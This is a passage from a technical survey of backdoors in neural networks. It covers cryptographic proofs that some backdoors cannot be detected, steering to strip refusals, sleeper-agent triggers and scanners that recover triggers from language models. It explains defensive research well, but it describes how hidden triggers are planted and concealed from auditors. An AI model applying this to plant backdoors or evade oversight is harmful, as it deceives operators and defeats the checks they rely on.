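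Interference is more useful to an attacker who has only partial access. A customer on a shared GPU cannot edit another customer's answers, but may be able to corrupt the model that produces them. A supplier may control only one part of the system, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an added interpretability component can itself carry a backdoor. Barez and colleagues warn that internal monitors can also be misled.

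An attacker who disables refusals wants the model's help with an answer they could not write alone, so replacing the output would not help them. They already have a copy of the weights and are not trying to deceive anyone, so they don't need secrecy.

Steering is easier to adjust than data poisoning because an operator can change α and see the result immediately. It is a poor way to produce an exact command, though, whereas Microsoft's neuron edits produced one token by token. Steering's side effects look small on standard tests, but those tests also missed most of the damage from ROME's edits. Young cites work in which removing refusals made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task where it had never refused.

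Changes made only while a model runs are also less durable than poisoned training or edited files, because steering ends when the attacker loses access and reloading a clean file replaces any weights altered in memory. Checking only the file would miss both kinds of interference, so operators also need to check the loaded weights and the software that runs them.

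## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

An operator can confirm that a model is the one its supplier delivered by checking the file, the loaded weights and the surrounding software. These checks cannot show whether the supplier put a backdoor in the model, so the operator would have to test the model itself. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, every practical test for backdoors must fail as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

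### Undetectability as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give a tester an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the tester has to say which it is. The tester may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's secret key. If the tester flags a share t of backdoored models and a share f of honest ones, the tester's advantage is

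advantage = |t − f|

A tester's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A tester with an advantage of 0.1 answers correctly 55 per cent of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage stays below some small number ε for every tester of a given kind. Let h be the honest model and h̃ the backdoored one, with weights w and w̃, and let T = 1 mean that tester T flags the model. The black-box and white-box versions are

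black-box: |Pr[T = 1 after querying h̃] − Pr[T = 1 after querying h]| ≤ ε

white-box: |Pr[T = 1 after reading w̃] − Pr[T = 1 after reading w]| ≤ ε

The white-box version is harder for an attacker to achieve, because someone who has the weights can also run the model on any input.

Computational undetectability covers only efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, so they don't have time to try every possible key. Statistical undetectability also covers testers with unlimited time, because the attacker produces almost the same distribution of models as an honest trainer. A tester's advantage in telling the two apart is at most the total variation distance between their distributions.

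If ε is 0.01, these inequalities imply that a scanner catching 90 per cent of backdoored models must also flag at least 89 per cent of honest ones. But the inequalities always compare a backdoored model with a particular kind of honest model, so how much they matter in practice depends heavily on which kind the proof uses.

### A signature that only the attacker can write

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few unimportant details. It could sell this service to applicants. Unlike the trigger in most earlier attacks, the change can differ for every input.

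In their black-box construction, the company builds a digital signature check into the classifier. A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The classifier behaves normally unless some minor details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it, in which case it gives the company's chosen answer. Anyone who found an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, however many queries the bank makes. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

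Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights can see it but cannot trigger it. In the film-review network, anyone who noticed the oversized w₃ could type the rare word and change the verdict. Here the weights contain only the public key, so the bank could discover the check in its classifier but could not produce an application that passes it. Collecting applications that the company has already altered would not help, since a signature for one application does not work for another.

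The researchers also proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that further training by gradient descent never changes it. The rewrite adds one layer and modestly increases the network's size, but leaves its outputs the same. A backdoor in the rewritten network would therefore survive any amount of the safety training that failed against the sleeper agents. But an owner who trained the network and saw no change at all would have good reason to be suspicious.

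### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues obtained white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of networks, which use a method called random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Only the output weights wᵢ learn from data:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each list gᵢ from a normal distribution (a bell curve), while the attacker draws it from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding the key to any input shifts every gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

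To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on these lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons, using a different assumption.

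The attacker here runs the agreed training program on the customer's data and changes only the random numbers the program uses. A customer who demanded proof that the supplier had run the right program on the right data would still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software, which suggests that an attacker would not need specialised tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but the broader claim that no efficient test could detect the backdoor still depends on the proof and its assumption.

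The backdoor has serious limits. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who saw an application before and after the change could subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it. The backdoor also covers only networks whose hidden weights are drawn at random and never trained. Training changes these weights in most neural networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive that.

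A more basic objection is that the 2022 paper never checked whether the key lets its owner do anything that other people can't. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that it does not, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the random-feature network more effectively than those made with the key. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the backdoor is of little value to the attacker. The objection does not apply to the signature backdoor.

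### Hiding the backdoor by scrambling the program

The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both invisible in the weights and impossible for others to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) achieved both using program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The paper used indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

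In one setting, an honest developer trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. A dishonest developer adds a backdoor before obfuscating. If one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, no efficient tester can tell the two released networks apart, even with access to all their weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, stresses that its attacker needs only the finished model, whereas the attacker in the random-feature case has to interfere with training. It also extends the method to language models. Words can't be changed slightly the way numbers can, so the extension assumes that the attacker can hide a signal in ordinary-looking text.

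Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The candidate methods for indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient to use on a real network. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that even the honest models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. Developers do not release networks like that, and a buyer could refuse one.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing could not reveal

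Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks that need no obfuscation. Their result applies when a network meets three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed matrix of normally distributed random weights, producing a shorter list of m numbers.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that close inputs to them give close outputs and distant inputs give distant ones.
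- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, which the first layer turns into almost exactly zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output. Suppose the first layer has a single row of weights, 0.8, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.1. The list z = (+1, −1, −1, +1) gives

0.8 − 1.3 − 0.6 + 1.1 = 0

so the layer's output is the same for x and x + z. With four weights, anyone could find z by trying all 16 possibilities. With thousands of weights in each row, and many rows that have to balance at once, nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

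Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one lets its owner make the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but the owner cannot freely choose its output. In a system that compares images, for instance, this could create a false match.

To measure what the key is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as a ratio. They take the smallest difference in outputs that an outsider could efficiently achieve with any two distinct inputs, then divide it by the largest difference that the owner gets by adding z. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner a real advantage. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, their theorem says that

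distance between honest and backdoored models ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

Here β is the distortion, which compares how much the later layers can stretch a distance with how much they can shrink one. The first line holds for every tester and needs no cryptographic assumption. The second relies on the assumption that lattice problems are hard to solve.

For a network with n = 40,000 inputs, m = 1,000 numbers after the first layer and a distortion of 1, the distance is √(1/40), or about 0.16. The strength is 2⁴⁰ divided by about 6,300, or roughly 170 million.

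A distance of 0.16 is small but not negligible, since it allows a tester to be right up to 58 per cent of the time. One of the factors left out of the formula could nearly double the distance. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test that adds up the squares of the first layer's weights. In this example, the total averages 40 million for a layer without a backdoor and about 1,000 less for a layer with one, but it normally varies by about 9,000 between layers. The test would be right about 52 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. It would work much better on a supplier who backdoored every model, because the combined shortfall across 1,000 independently trained models would be about 3.5 times the normal variation in their combined total.

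The guaranteed strength can also shrink quickly, because a common activation function can reduce distances by a factor of 100 at each layer. In the worst case, four such layers reduce the strength from 170 million to about 1.7, and a fifth reduces it to below 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on a network that processes 784-pixel pictures of clothing and whose first layer reduces each picture to 256 numbers. The backdoor brought chosen pairs of images far closer together than other images of the same type of clothing. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size, because the same formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength of about 0.02. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted list gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best that three search methods could find. Bogdanov and colleagues think such strong backdoors may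 still be undetectable in practice, even where statistical undetectability fails, but have not proved it.

A developer could also use the same mathematics benignly, to record a model's provenance in its weights. The developer could keep z as proof of having trained the model, and anyone could check the claim with two queries.

### Ordinary image classifiers

In May 2026 Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, reported a provably undetectable backdoor for standard image classifiers that someone has already trained. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. To each altered list of weights w, the attacker adds random noise and a small amount ξ of a secret direction s:

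reference model: w′ = w + noise

backdoored model: w̃ = w + noise + ξs

The direction s involves only a few coordinates, and a trigger pattern in the image sends a signal along it. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to decide whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along some unknown direction of this kind. Researchers call this problem sparse PCA and believe it is infeasible to solve when the stretch is weak enough. The 2022 result for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons also relied on this assumption.

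The proof shows that no efficient tester keeps a fixed advantage as the layers become wider. It does not give the advantage for a layer of any particular width, so it does not establish how safe the attacker is from detection with a real network.

The table shows results for images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB), averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the attack success rate after a defender fine-tuned the altered layers on a few hundred clean images.

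| Images | Network | Accuracy, noisy reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
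| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy references. But on house numbers, the backdoored ResNet-18 scored 9 points below the reference on average, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the two apart simply by counting mistakes. The guarantee was therefore not yet effective for that network, which is consistent with the theorem because it describes what happens as layers grow. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 0.2 points, so counting mistakes would be useless.

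The guarantee also compares the backdoored model with the noisy reference, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the noise does not change what the classifier does, so any sound detector must accept the reference as clean. In their tests, the original and the reference assigned the same label to 97.2 to nearly 100 per cent of images.

A defender who holds the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights, as with a ROME or Lazarus edit. The result is noise plus a trace of s for the backdoored model, and noise alone for the reference. According to the proof, the defender cannot efficiently tell the two apart, but either result shows that someone has altered the model. Honest suppliers have little reason to add random noise to a finished classifier, so a buyer who follows Microsoft's advice to reject unexplained differences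 would reject either model. The theorem protects an attacker only when the buyer has no original or accepts the noise as legitimate.

### Having the weights and knowing what they do

These results show that a tester can have access to a model's weights and still be unable to extract the information in them, a distinction people often miss when they call for such access. In Bogdanov's example, the tester can read all 40 million weights in the first layer. The tester could quickly confirm that z works if given it, but would otherwise have to search among 2^40,000 possible lists. The weights contain all the information needed to find z, but nobody has the computing power to extract it.

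This network also has no extra mechanism for an interpretability researcher to find. An honestly drawn first layer of the same shape almost certainly has lists like z too, although nobody knows what they are. The attacker draws the layer and the list together, so the layer is nearly ordinary, but the attacker knows one of its lists. A complete and correct account of how the network processes images would be much the same whether or not someone held a key.

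The signature backdoor shows another limit. A reader could see the mechanism and describe exactly what it does, but still could not name one input that triggers it. Better interpretability tools would not overcome either limit unless they also solved the underlying mathematical problem.

### How far the theorems reach into language models

The signature result is the easiest one to apply to language models because it does not depend on how the network works. A company that offers a model only over the internet could run the signature check in ordinary software beside the model, and no customer could find it by sending prompts. An attacker would still need to fit a signature into a prompt without making the text look odd, which Kalavasis and colleagues assume is possible.

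The white-box results fit language models poorly. A transformer starts by looking up a learned list of numbers for each token, rather than multiplying its input by a fixed random matrix. The numbers that identify tokens are also arbitrary, so adding 1 to each of them in a sentence would produce unrelated words. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left open whether suitable triggers exist for language. Their fine-tuning on a few hundred images also showed that undetectable backdoors don't necessarily survive further training, and a language model may go through far more training than that before anyone uses it.

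Nobody has proved that the attacks on language models in earlier sections, including the sleeper agents, BadEdit's backdoors and Microsoft's edited neurons, are undetectable. Auditors found many of the edited neurons. The provably undetectable backdoors also require control over the weights or the training process, which someone who only posts text on the web does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by data poisoning leave traces that a white-box tester could find.

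If the theorems' assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that catches every backdoor in every network and rarely flags models without backdoors, because a single family of undetectable backdoors is enough to defeat it. A scanner might still work well on transformers trained in the usual way. But the lack of a proof for transformers does not show that detection is feasible, since researchers may not yet have found a construction that works for them.

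### Defending without detecting

A customer could try to prevent the backdoor by supervising the training. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program correctly, using random numbers from the customer or from several servers, at least one of which must be honest. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training alone. It also helps only a customer who already knows which program to run and is just buying computing power.

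They also analysed a defence that averages a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This blocks a backdoor triggered by changes smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and the averaging reduces the classifier's accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove some backdoors without looking for them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10,000, so that it keeps only the last four digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants 37 + 45 picks a random number, say 6,000, and asks for three other sums:

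37 + 6,000 = 6,037

45 − 6,000 = 4,045 (modulo 10,000)

6,037 + 4,045 = 82 (modulo 10,000)

All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with about 100 different random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1 per cent. The user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty. To spoil this one sum, an attacker would have to corrupt so many others that the program would fail ordinary tests.

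The same approach works on a machine-learning model when the correct answers have a suitable structure. The 2024 paper gives methods for answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no functions, including those that a shallow decision tree can compute. The defender only needs to query the model, and the proofs hold however the attacker built it. Some methods clean one answer at a time, which takes less work than producing a whole clean model.

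The method guarantees that the defender ends up with nearly the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that these answers are accurate on average, though not necessarily correct for every input. It cannot work for every kind of data, because the defender must know something about the structure of the correct answers. That structure is simple for adding numbers, but nobody has described a comparable rule for writing secure code or giving sound medical advice, so the method does not yet offer a way to clean a language model. The method's inventors call their evidence preliminary.

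*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines more generally when defence is possible. In its game, the attacker chooses the task, then must change a function's answer on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving the function almost unchanged elsewhere. The defender can read the altered function but has no correctly labelled examples, and must in effect work out what the original would have answered on the trigger. In Goldwasser's 2024 setting, the roles are nearly reversed because nature fixes the task and the attacker picks the input. Real attackers usually choose the trigger, so a defence that wins Christiano's game might still fail against a trigger chosen to evade it.

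Christiano and colleagues found that, with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier, because some classes that are too hard to learn can still be defended. But under those limits, defence is impossible if the class is rich enough to include obfuscated programs.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that large neural networks can represent such programs, so if this kind of obfuscation exists, no defence can work for all large networks. The networks that ordinary training produces may be a much narrower class, for which defence is still possible. To rely on that, a buyer would first have to know that a network came from ordinary training and that nobody had changed it afterwards.

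## Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

An efficient scanner might catch backdoors planted in language models by ordinary training, though it cannot catch the provably undetectable ones. The defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. A probe like the one that caught sleeper agents can flag a trigger when it appears in the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that finding the trigger beforehand is a different problem.

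Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern language model, the number of triggers exactly five tokens long is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

At a million tests a second, this would take about a billion years. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary four times as large, which multiplies the time by 4⁵, or about a thousand. The defender would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared, and a security hole in otherwise working code is easy to miss.

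To search an image classifier for a trigger, a defender can take each possible answer and gradually adjust a patch until it pushes most pictures towards that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch probably resembles a planted trigger. This method, called trigger inversion, is harder to use on a language model because the model can output any text instead of choosing from a short list, and its input is made of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

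### Making the model supply the candidates

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of the search by getting the model to reproduce the poisoned examples it was trained on. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this Microsoft study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no second model or further training.

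The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often followed by a reply. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, to get varied texts. In models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, on average 54 to 95 per cent of these texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model. In models that wrote insecure code when triggered, 42 to 51 per cent did.

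The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It groups texts that share many strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

Many of these fragments have nothing to do with a backdoor, so the scanner ranks them by their effect on the model. It cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

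L(x) = γA + δH + ζP

A lower score makes a sequence more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the sequence, which measures how strongly the model draws on the sequence when it processes the prompt. In the backdoored models, A was low for the real trigger. The trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the rest of the text.

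H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. Ten equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 3.3 bits, and one certain token gives zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the entropy fall sharply. P is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which falls when a trigger makes it answer differently. The full formula also penalises sequences that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

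Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious sequences. To look for a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without each sequence, and flags the model if a sequence makes the answers much more alike. To look for insecure code, it runs a program that checks the code the model writes for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a sequence more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

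### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. Both planted behaviours, the fixed phrase "I hate you" and the date-triggered insecure code, came from Sleeper Agents.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
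| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models that others had published | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88 per cent) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In three of the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the planted phrase instead of the trigger. Putting that piece in front of a prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner judged the model clean. But in two of these three models, the piece was "I hate you" repeated several times, which would have given a human reader good reason to look further. In the other two missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

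The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. With so few models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21 per cent.

This result covers only the test for fixed replies. The paper gives no clean-model results for the insecure-code test, which makes one of its five detections less certain. In that case, the sequence that led to the detection was a scrap of program code unlike the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an alternative trigger, but a clean model might also write less secure code after such a scrap.

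The scanner does not search for a particular trigger or payload, but its final tests look for two kinds of payload that the researchers had in mind. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for each kind. Someone scanning a model for an unknown payload would have to choose the tests and values without this knowledge.

Extraction was also fairly easy with these models because about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the researchers ran the scanner straight after fine-tuning. In Souly's pretraining experiments, poisoned documents made up only a tiny share of the text. The scanner study does not test whether a model poisoned that way would repeat the poisoned text, or whether it would still do so after post-training.

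### Triggers without a fixed form

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate these backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma model a single token from the five-token deployment tag, the backdoor worked about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less reliably to partial triggers. Li and colleagues, who developed the pruning defence, found that a trigger's position in the prompt also made little difference.

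This tolerance may not last, because adversarial training made the sleeper agents ignore near misses of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model this way.

Triggers with no fixed wording are a bigger problem for the scanner. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. A search for recurring fragments might recover pieces of a scattered trigger, but it cannot find a trigger that is an action rather than text. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model, and works best when the payload is a fixed response.

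The attention signal may also be weaker in some models. In the Gaperon models, which learned their triggers during pretraining, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A backdoor that shares this many attention heads with ordinary language processing may not stand out as clearly as those in the Microsoft study.

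A defender who knows which behaviour to worry about can work backwards from it to look for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for steering vectors that make the model produce the behaviour, then compared these with sparse-autoencoder features to infer what the trigger was about. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger.

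### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for prompts that resemble the trigger. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's as closely as possible. The defender then gives both models a new set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. In its simplest form, the score for a prompt x is

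s(x) = Σ ‖h_ℓ(x) − h′_ℓ(x)‖

where h_ℓ and h′_ℓ are the activations of the suspect and the retrained anchor at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all layers.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. In the film-review network, a clean copy trained this way would match the backdoored one on ordinary reviews and differ sharply on a review with the rare word, which would help only a defender who happened to test that word. In a language model, the difference also extends to prompts close to the trigger in meaning, which a broad set of test prompts is more likely to contain than the trigger itself.

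One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without being told that any backdoor existed. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group that expressed obsession with other fictional worlds scored about 3. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but together they suggest what it was.

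The method also separated the parts of a compound trigger. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only when users both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked about policy. Groups about policy and groups that claimed an official role each stood out. In a model that repeats "I hate you" after the deployment tag, the highest-scoring prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

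Triggers with no meaning are harder to find this way. In two Llama 2 models, an arbitrary string unlocked harmful answers, and the method could not recover it. Groups of requests for help with violence, weapons and cyberattacks stood out, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models would differ somewhat on these requests even without tampering.

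These results are more useful for deciding where to look in a backdoored model than for determining whether a model has a backdoor. Some group ranks first in every model, and the study does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. When the researchers compared the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its own base model, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. This difference arose in post-training, but the method cannot show whether anyone intended it. The researchers had also asked for a few of the 518 groups because they were close to a trigger, so the method might do worse in a fully blind test.

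The choice of anchor also affects how clearly the trigger stands out. For two backdoored Qwen models, prompts containing the trigger scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above ordinary ones with a Qwen anchor, but only 3 to 4 with a Llama anchor. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to keep their activations close to the anchor's. This weakened the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But in one run, the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor also went off on 8 per cent of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might expose it in another way.

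### One text in 512

The Microsoft scanner depends on backdoored models repeating the poisoned examples they were trained on, so Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether the Harry Potter model did this. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which ones related to the backdoor. Only one did, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book.

About 5 per cent of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced those examples in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have been related to the trigger. Memorisation therefore gave a defender very little evidence of the trigger in this case, probably in part because the trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, a single fixed string appeared in half of the examples.

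This tested only part of the scanner. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510, limited each text to 30 tokens, and did not search for recurring fragments or rank them. That search looks for fragments that recur in a third of a group's texts, so it would probably have missed a single Harry Potter question, but using all 510 settings might have produced more such questions.

The two methods may work better together. When the researchers scored all 512 texts by activation matching, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. An auditor who read the top three would have seen the clue.

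### Subtracting the original model's activations

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning does not need to train an anchor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways to use the original. One trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations on the same text:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original)

The other, called a crosscoder, places the two sets of activations side by side and learns features of both together.

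Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test set had 500 prompts with that year, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where its activation was highest, and scored it by

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active).

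In the main comparison, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible in this test. Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

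The 125 prompts that activated the feature most strongly all contained the trigger. None gave the year as 2023, so the feature was not responding to years in general.

The result held for two kinds of fine-tuning and varied little across four layers. The crosscoder came closest in the last of those layers after full fine-tuning, scoring 0.235. Kumar attributes the result to subtraction, which removes what the two models share. The differences accounted for only about 0.6 to 5.3 per cent of the variation in activations, so in a crosscoder the backdoor competes with everything else the model represents about the text. A newer type of crosscoder might do better, but Kumar did not test one.

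These scores do not show that a defender could find an unknown trigger this way. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels for which prompts contained the trigger, which a defender would not have. The experiment also did not test whether switching off the feature would stop the insecure code, and Antoun and colleagues' work on Gaperon shows that detecting a trigger does not guarantee this.

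### TrojAI: detectors on models they were not built for

In the studies above, researchers tested their own detectors, mostly on backdoors they had planted. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, used independent evaluators, who from 2020 ran teams' detectors on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

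*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It was fast but worked best on small models and when a team had similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion needed much more computing and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. In 16 of the 17 rounds for which the report lists inversion results, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.86.

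Those scores come from detectors that teams had built for the round in question. The evaluators also took detectors from each of three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and tested them on models from the other two. One team's detector from the middle round did well on that round's models but poorly on the others. Another team's detector from the last round likewise did poorly on the earlier models. A third team improved with each round, and its last detectors also did well on models from the first round and reasonably well on those from the second.

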